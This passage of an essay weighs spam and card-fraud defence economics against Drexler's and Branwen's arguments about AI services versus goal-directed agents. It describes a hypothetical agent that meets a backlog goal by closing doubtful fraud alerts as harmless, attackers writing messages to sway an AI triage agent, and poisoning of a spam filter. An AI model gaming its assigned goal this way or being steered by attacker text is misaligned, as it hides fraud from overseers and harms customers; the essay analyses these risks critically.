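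These ratios show that spam is very wasteful, but a defence can cost a hundred times what the attackers earn and still be worth paying for, because usable email is worth far more to most people than their share of the filtering bill. Defence is also affordable in a rich country. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* puts the cost of defending against botnets and similar criminal infrastructure at tens of dollars per person, and Clayton gives about $100 per person for defence against cybercrime in general.

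Both cybercrime studies recommended spending less on products such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals. Every provider has to filter the output of the same few botnets, whereas arresting the botnets' owners would protect everyone at once. In 2012 the researchers blamed the lack of arrests partly on poor cooperation from Russia. They also expected people to move to companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose webmail had good spam protection.

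Chip terminals were the largest single expense that Anderson and colleagues identified for cards. The market leader sold $907 million worth in 2010 and had 38 per cent of the market, which implies worldwide sales of about $2.4 billion. The researchers guessed that complete systems cost three times as much, but counted only the terminals as a security cost because shops need most of the rest to take payments anyway.

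Refusing honest customers may cost shops more than fraud does. Anderson and colleagues cite a survey in which online merchants rejected 4.3 per cent of orders for fear of fraud. The survey came from a company that sells fraud prevention, and some of the rejected orders were fraudulent, so the researchers assumed that a competent merchant turned away valid orders worth 2 per cent of its sales. British online sales were about £50 billion a year, so the valid orders rejected would be worth about £1 billion. Reported internet fraud on British cards was £135 million in 2010.

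A refused sale costs a shop its profit, not the full price. If the average shop made the same 25 per cent as the one that earned £20 on £80 shoes, the £1 billion of rejected orders would have cost shops £250 million in profit, still nearly twice the reported fraud. The economy lost less, because many of those customers would have bought the same thing elsewhere. The 2 per cent is also an assumption, and the estimate is more than a decade old.

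UK Finance's fraud statistics do not include the number of honest payments that banks refuse, so they cannot show whether the fraud rate fell because models improved or because banks lowered their thresholds and also blocked more good customers.

Neobanks (online banks without branches) and similar financial technology companies increased their spending on fraud prevention from $1.8 million to $8 million each, according to PYMNTS's *Fraud Becomes a Bigger Cost of Running a Neobank* (2026). Their average fraud losses rose from $800,000 to $2.84 million, but the loss rate fell from 0.90 to 0.72 basis points.

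Losses can rise while the loss rate falls only if volume grows faster than losses. Dividing the losses by the rates suggests that the average company's volume grew from about $8.9 billion to $39 billion. On that estimate, spending on prevention rose more than fourfold but stayed at about 2 basis points of volume. The share lost to fraud fell, so these companies met the definition of parity. The calculation uses survey averages, though, and the companies that answered may not have been the same each time.

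These companies now spend almost three times as much on preventing fraud as they lose to it. Clayton found that defending against cybercrime in general also cost more than the crimes themselves. The companies' spending may still be justified, because losses would presumably be much higher without it.

### How much credit classifiers deserve

Most explanations for the fall in card fraud involve several defences. FICO, which sells fraud models, attributes the American decline after 1992 to "many factors", including security features on the cards and customers who take better care of their PINs. The Nilson Report credits AI together with PINs, chips, encryption and tokenization, which replaces a card number with a substitute that a thief can't use elsewhere. Clayton credits "better analytics plus chip-and-pin". None measures how much each defence contributed, and no study appears to have done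 so for a whole country.

In the British figures, the fraud rate fell by 2.7 basis points between 2016 and 2025. A drop in counterfeit card fraud accounts for about 0.5 basis points of that, mostly because of chips. A drop in card-not-present fraud accounts for about 1.8 basis points, or two-thirds of the fall. Chips don't stop someone typing stolen details into a website, so this drop is mainly due to fraud models, identity checks and other online defences.

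The timing suggests that identity checks caused much of the fall in card-not-present fraud. This fraud was about 6 basis points of all card spending in both 2016 and 2020, then fell to 3.8 by 2023 as strong customer authentication spread. It was 4.1 in 2025, after criminals learned to trick customers into revealing their passcodes. If steady improvements in fraud-detection models had been the main cause of the fall, the rate should have started falling before 2020. But growing attacks may have hidden earlier improvements, and the pandemic changed how people shopped in the same years.

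The effects of models and identity checks are also hard to separate, because a model's score often decides whether a customer has to prove their identity. Suppose that out of every £100 of attempted fraud, a model alone would stop £50, an identity check alone would stop £60, and the two together would stop £80. Adding the model would stop another £20 at a bank that already has the check, but £50 at a bank with no defences. Both figures are correct, so the model's contribution has no single value.

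Australian cards had a fraud rate of 107.5 basis points on online purchases from overseas merchants in 2024–25, against 7.5 on those from domestic merchants. The banks that issued the cards could score both kinds of payment, so their models are unlikely to explain the fourteenfold gap. Evans and McGregor attribute the low domestic rate to industry rules and strong customer authentication, among other measures. At the overseas businesses with the most fraud, nearly all the fraudulent payments went through without authentication. But the two groups of merchants sell different things, and some kinds of business attract more fraud wherever they are.

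Policing changed too. A bank-funded British police unit estimates that it prevented £273 million of fraud in 2025, up from £64.9 million in 2024. As with payments that banks refuse, nobody can check how much the arrested criminals would have stolen. But if the estimate is even roughly right, arrests can affect the national fraud figures even when the detection models stay the same.

It is no longer practical to compare banks that use AI with banks that do not. PYMNTS's *Banks Narrow Fraud Technology Divide but Deliver Uneven Results* (2026) describes a survey of American institutions in which 96 per cent used AI against fraud, and all of them analysed customer behaviour. Large banks and financial technology companies still reported sharply different changes in their losses. Having the technology evidently does not determine the result, which may depend more on how well a bank uses it or on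 which banks criminals attack.

Spam raises the same difficulty, because a content filter might have caught much of what a provider's earlier checks had already stopped.

A company can measure its own model much better than anyone can from national statistics, by using the few payments it approves whatever their score. The shop in the earlier example approved one in fifty of its flagged payments, and 10 of those turned out to be fraudulent. Multiplying by fifty gives an estimate of 500 frauds among all the flagged payments. The model therefore stopped about 490 frauds that would have succeeded even with the shop's other defences in place. The same test shows how many honest customers the model turns away. If banks pooled such results, they could replace much of the guesswork in the figures for prevented fraud.

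## Whether the defence has needed goal-directed AI agents

Spam filters and fraud models have relied heavily on people to notice new tricks, work out how to counter them and change the software. The dispute about AI services and agents is partly about whether software will eventually have to take over that work.

### Drexler's case for services

Drexler argues for AI services because people value an AI system for what it does, not for having its own goals. He argues against agents that pursue broad goals in the world and redesign themselves as they do so. He accepts agents with stable, bounded jobs and counts them as a kind of service.

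A service still has to change when the world does. In Drexler's model, a separate development process defines what the service should do, designs and tests it, releases it, collects feedback from use and upgrades it. AI can help with every step. Because the product is separate from this process, developers can test each new version before release and use rival systems to look for its weaknesses. A self-modifying agent would combine the product and the process, making both harder to inspect.

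Drexler also argues that services learn faster when they pool their experience, and gives self-driving cars as an example. If 1,000 cars send their records to one development team, the team gathers experience 1,000 times as fast as a single car could. If one car handles an unusual junction badly, and the developers promptly correct the error and update the whole fleet, the other 999 cars never make that mistake.

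Competition might still force people to give up control if they decide too slowly. Drexler concedes this for what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where a delay can mean losing. Strategic decisions are less urgent and have higher stakes. An AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can use its abilities and still choose for themselves. They can also decide in advance how the system should respond to an emergency. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to plan but allows for an immediate counterstrike.

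Drexler's report also distinguishes three roles for people in AI research. They can participate in the work, which may slow it down. They can also guide it by setting objectives and judging results, or monitor it so they can step in if something goes wrong. Drexler argues that guidance and monitoring need not slow research down. But he limits this argument to basic research on AI and leaves out systems that act directly on the world, so it doesn't establish that people can oversee fraud detection without slowing it down.

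The chapters that make these arguments do not mention spam or payment fraud, so applying the arguments here is an outside test of Drexler's view. It is a harder test than his example of the cars because a fraudster who finds a weakness will exploit it until somebody closes it, while a difficult junction stays the same as engineers work on it.

### Branwen's case for agents

In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues the opposing case, that agents will beat tools because they act faster and learn better. A tool AI, in his sense, works out an answer and leaves people to act on it, as a map program suggests a route for a driver to follow, while an agent AI takes the action itself.

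The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. As the software gets faster, a company therefore gains more by removing the supervisor.

Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", a human and a computer play as a team. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later they mostly chose between moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

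Branwen's argument about learning starts from the fact that some examples teach a model much more than others. Suppose all payments above some cutoff between £0 and £1,000 are fraudulent, all those below it are genuine, and a model has to find the cutoff to the nearest pound. It will need roughly 1,000 labels if the payments are picked at random, but only ten if it can choose which payments to have labelled. It can request the label for a £500 payment first, then for one of £250 or £750, halving the range each time.

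Real fraud has no such neat cutoff, but the principle still applies. Records of ordinary use contain few of the unusual cases in which a model trained only on them would fail, and an opponent has every reason to look for those cases. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, reached positions that no human had recorded, and improved from professional to superhuman level. A fraud detection system that could search for its own weaknesses in this way might fix one before a criminal found it.

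Branwen adds that an agent can always choose only to give advice, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool. Regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption of agents, but the competitive pressure remains.

Other critics doubt that narrow systems can keep up with broad ones. Rohin Shah, in a 2019 summary of Drexler's report, pointed to fields such as computer vision, where one model trained on the whole task had beaten systems assembled by people from separate parts. Shah expected services to arrive first, because they need less computing power, but did not accept that they would stay competitive. A later commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argued that AI had already moved towards unified systems, citing ChatGPT as an example.

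### Who did the adapting

If this case is right about spam and fraud, bounded classifiers should have fallen behind unless something else supplied the initiative. In the examples from earlier sections, people supplied most of it:

| What changed | Example | What people did | What software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features the model uses | Decoding disguised letters at Hotmail | Noticed the trick and wrote the decoder | Recalculated the weights |
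| Rules | 367 new rules in one SpamAssassin release | Studied recent spam and wrote the rules | Applied them to every message |
| Labels | Hotmail's volunteers and banks' fraud investigators | Judged individual messages and payments | Picked which ones to show them, then retrained |
| Investigations | Checks on suspicious card payments | Phoned customers and identified new kinds of attack | Ranked the alerts |
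| The channel itself | Chip cards, DMARC and strong customer authentication | Agreed on new requirements and imposed them | Carried out the new checks |

Software adapted by itself in limited ways. Falcon updated its profile of each customer after every payment, and Microsoft's fraud system recalculated each product's fraud rate every day. But people had chosen to measure a customer's average purchase and a product's recent fraud rate. People also made the decision to extract text from pictures in response to image spam.

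The people in the table pursued a goal over time, chose their own methods and changed them when the opponent did. A bank's fraud department as a whole is therefore a goal-directed system that contains a narrow classifier. Its record shows that the AI itself did not have to be goal-directed, but tests of filters that nobody updated suggest that a classifier still needed people to direct it. The 2007 release of SpamAssassin, for example, recognised none of a kind of spam that became more common after it came out.

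Branwen's argument about unfamiliar cases predicts exactly that failure. The evidence on choosing data also favours Branwen. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' fraud detector did much better with labels for payments it had picked out for investigators, and Sculley and Wachman's spam filter needed only a limited number of labels because it chose which ones to request.

But these systems gained from choosing their data without being free to choose their goals. The spam filter could only request the correct label for a message. The shop that approves one in fifty of its flagged payments also experiments to learn, but a person sets the fraction and so limits the cost. Branwen's essay counts many such small choices as agency, and by that broad definition good filters have long had some. Even an ordinary spam filter acts without human approval when it quarantines a message. Drexler's argument concerns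 much greater agency, in which a system chooses its own means to an open-ended end, and the improvements in filtering did not require that.

AlphaGo's method is harder to transfer. The rules of Go never change, so a program can generate millions of games and determine the winner of each one with certainty. The nearest equivalent in spam filtering was Dalvi and colleagues' simulated contest, in which the spammer could add words or swap them for synonyms. A filter trained only in that contest would never have encountered image spam, because the simulated spammer could not attach pictures.

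Drexler is right that pooling helps. Thousands of banks train Falcon on shared data, and Hotmail drew its labels from more than 100,000 volunteers. But his calculation for the cars assumes that errors are corrected quickly, and fraud labels often arrive late. If a gang commits 50 frauds a day and the bank takes three weeks to learn of them and update the model, the gang commits 1,050 frauds before the update. A weakness in a shared model also affects every bank that uses it.

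His division between tactical and strategic decisions fits much of the record. The classifier decides on each payment in a fraction of a second, and having a person approve every one would be too expensive. Card networks and governments had years to debate and introduce chip cards and strong authentication. But much of the contest falls between these levels, when somebody has to notice an unfamiliar attack and devise a response within hours. A fixed classifier can't devise that response, and a committee would take too long. Investigators and engineers have done this work so far, and Branwen's argument about slow humans applies most directly to it.

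The move towards broader models has changed less than one might expect from Shah's argument. Stripe's large payments model and general-purpose language models may well replace many narrower ones. But a general model that reads a message and returns a score is still performing a bounded task, so this trend alone doesn't turn spam filters into goal-directed agents.

Defenders reached parity in several areas without goal-directed AI, but such AI might have done better. No bank or email provider appears to have published a long comparison of human-led and autonomous defences against the same opponents.

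### When people become the slow part

Suppose a bank takes ten hours to respond to a new kind of attack. Investigators spend eight of those hours confirming the fraud and writing a rule, and computers spend the other two testing the rule on past payments. Faster computers could save at most two hours.

Whether a ten-hour response is fast enough depends on how often the fraudsters change methods. If they change once a day, the new rule protects customers for the remaining 14 hours. If AI helps them change every eight hours, the rule is always ready too late. An AI system that did the investigators' part in one hour would cut the response to three hours, so the rule would work for five hours out of every eight.

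A bank under this pressure has a strong reason to automate the investigators' work, as Branwen would expect, but it could do so without handing over the whole problem. Following Drexler's idea of advance planning, the bank might authorise software to limit small payments whenever refusals surge, as they may when criminals test stolen cards. The limit could expire after two hours unless a person renewed it. The software would respond in seconds, but people would already have decided which responses it could use and how much harm a mistake could do.

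A plan made in advance works only against attacks that someone has roughly foreseen. For a new kind of attack, an AI system might have to investigate, propose a rule and ask a person to approve it. That approval can become a formality. If the system suggests 200 rules a day and an engineer has two minutes for each, the engineer will probably accept nearly all of them. Branwen sees signs of this in the American drone programme, where a shortage of pilots and operational pressure seemed to be reducing human control to routine approval.

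Chess is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a bank removed the engineer altogether, because a chess program can measure its success by games won. A bank has to weigh fraud against refused customers, privacy and the law, and some of the harm never appears in its data. Even if a person is too slow to improve individual decisions, the bank may still need one to notice that the system is reducing fraud by turning away too many honest people.

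### AI agents in banks and email security

Email companies and banks have started to give some of the investigators' work to software they call AI agents. Most have a bounded task, such as deciding whether an alert is genuine, but can choose some of the steps themselves. Drexler would classify such an agent as a service.

Microsoft announced an AI agent for handling phishing reports in 2025. When employees report a suspicious email, a security analyst normally has to check it. According to Microsoft figures cited in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025), about 90 per cent of reported emails are harmless, and clearing one can take an analyst up to 30 minutes. At a company with 1,000 reports a month, analysts could spend up to 450 hours on 900 harmless messages.

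The agent starts work whenever a user reports an email. It uses a language model to judge the message, closes the report by itself if it considers the message harmless, and passes malicious cases that need human expertise to an analyst. Administrators can restrict what it does. The current version, Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent*, also handles other kinds of security alert. It records the reasons for each verdict and can learn from analysts' corrections, but only those they explicitly provide and approve. This requirement should make it harder for an attacker to mistrain the agent, as Nelson and colleagues did with SpamBayes.

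The agent's most consequential power is closing a report without asking anyone. Passing a harmless message to an analyst wastes half an hour, but if the agent closes a report of real phishing, the analyst may never look at the message, and the company may lose its best chance to warn other employees who received it. The agent also has to read text that the attacker wrote, so spammers who once added innocent words to influence a filter can try to write messages that influence the agent's judgement.

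Microsoft says the agent identified 6.5 times as many malicious alerts, improved the accuracy of verdicts by 77 per cent, and let analysts spend 53 per cent more time on real threats. It also reports a 40 per cent cut in the time taken to resolve cases. These are the seller's own early results, and the accuracy figure is puzzling. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a relative rise of 77 per cent means it was at most about 56 per cent before, yet an analyst who called every report harmless would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. Microsoft may have measured only the malicious messages, or meant that mistakes fell by 77 per cent.

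FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says AI agents have halved the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, money laundering and sanctions breaches (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The saving on a whole case is smaller, because the agents speed up only the research (Amdahl's law). If an investigator spent 36 minutes of a one-hour case on research and 24 on phoning the customer and making a decision, halving the research would cut the case to 42 minutes, so the investigator could handle about 43 per cent more cases.

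By investigating those extra cases, the bank could catch some frauds that used to rank just below the investigators' daily cutoff, and it would get more of the fresh labels that helped so much in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' tests. However, FNBO's figure measures time, not accuracy or customers' losses, and a faster investigation is an improvement only if its conclusions are at least as accurate.

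Closing reports and gathering evidence are fairly modest responsibilities. An agent that wrote and deployed fraud rules unsupervised would take over much more of the work in the table, and a bad rule could block thousands of honest customers within minutes. Cao (2026) argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that, besides judging an agent's abilities, a bank has to settle how much to delegate, what a mistake would cost and who can intervene.

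Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent may take an unexpected step towards its assigned goal and create a weakness that is hard to spot at the time. The problem can then grow as the agent continues to work inside a bank's systems. For example, an agent told to reduce the backlog of alerts might close the doubtful ones as harmless. The backlog would shrink, but fraud would rise, and the closed cases could enter the training data as genuine payments and teach the fraud model to miss similar fraud.

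This risk grows with the agent's freedom, so banks have a reason to keep its task narrow. But every limit also leaves more decisions to people, who may be slower than the attack. Branwen's own example of high-speed trading shows both problems. Firms that put many people into the process could not compete, and when Knight Capital's trading software went wrong, people struggled to step in before the losses mounted.

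### Four limits on generalising

Defenders might do much worse against other adaptive opponents, because several features of spam and fraud made their work easier.

Spammers and fraudsters had to invent new tricks themselves, but they could use software to carry out attacks at scale. The Storm botnet sent hundreds of millions of messages in a few weeks, and software could test thousands of stolen cards. Filters have therefore long faced automated volume, unlike institutions that relied on the effort of writing to limit how much they received. In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had to stop accepting stories because it received so many written by AI. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes similar floods in courts, academic journals and hiring, and notes that many institutions have responded by using AI themselves.

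The reply is weaker when attackers invent new methods. A fraudster learns within seconds whether a payment went through, while the bank may wait weeks for a chargeback. An AI system that designs its own variations could exploit this difference far more than a person could. Faster AI at the bank would not make the cardholder notice the theft sooner. Limits on repeated attempts, such as those Stripe uses against card testing, slow the attacker's learning, so they may become more important than faster retraining.

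Spammers and fraudsters also wanted a profit, so defenders could win by making attacks too expensive, as the figures for the Storm campaign suggested. A hostile government or a terrorist group may be willing to lose money, but raising its costs still helps because it can afford fewer attempts. A budget of $1 million covers 100,000 attempts at $10 each but only 1,000 at $1,000 each.

If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts still give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A bank would be very pleased to cut successful frauds from about 100 to one, but a single successful attack on a power grid might be a disaster. The lesson from spam therefore applies best to opponents who need to succeed repeatedly and will give up when the returns are poor.

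A related limit is that defenders could withstand frequent losses. Card fraud took only a few pence of every £100 spent on British cards, and banks or merchants usually bore the loss. Each detected theft also gave defenders a labelled example for training the next model. Learning from failures in this way is unacceptable where a single failure could kill many people. Even within payment fraud, a person who loses their savings to a fake investment may not be able to absorb the loss, although the banking system can.

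Defenders in fields that cannot tolerate errors can learn from near misses and staged attacks, including the adversarial testing that Drexler recommends. Staged attacks help only as far as the testers can anticipate a real opponent. This limit does not favour agents over services, because an agent that learns by trial and error also needs errors to learn from and would be at least as dangerous in such a field.

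Finally, defenders often controlled the channel and could change its rules. Classifiers might have fallen behind if they had always had to work with magnetic stripes and unauthenticated email. Investment and romance scams support this objection, since many begin on social media, which banks do not control, and British losses from them have grown sharply.

Defenders never had complete control, though. Nobody owned email, and the large providers could make bulk senders authenticate their mail only because those senders needed to reach the providers' users. In Britain, new refund rules gave banks that received stolen money a reason to check accounts more carefully. Other fields may be able to change incentives in the same way, but only if a regulator or a dominant company has the power to act. A goal-directed AI agent might suggest a better rule for social media companies, but it would not supply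 the authority to enforce it.

Banks may also be losing some control as customers begin letting software make their payments. Two industry leaders quoted in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) said that banks had not built their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer. Checks for unusual typing or hesitation are of little use when no person is typing. Banks can ask for new standards that limit what a customer's agent may spend and identify the agent, much as DMARC identifies a sender's domain, but they will need the agents' makers to adopt them.
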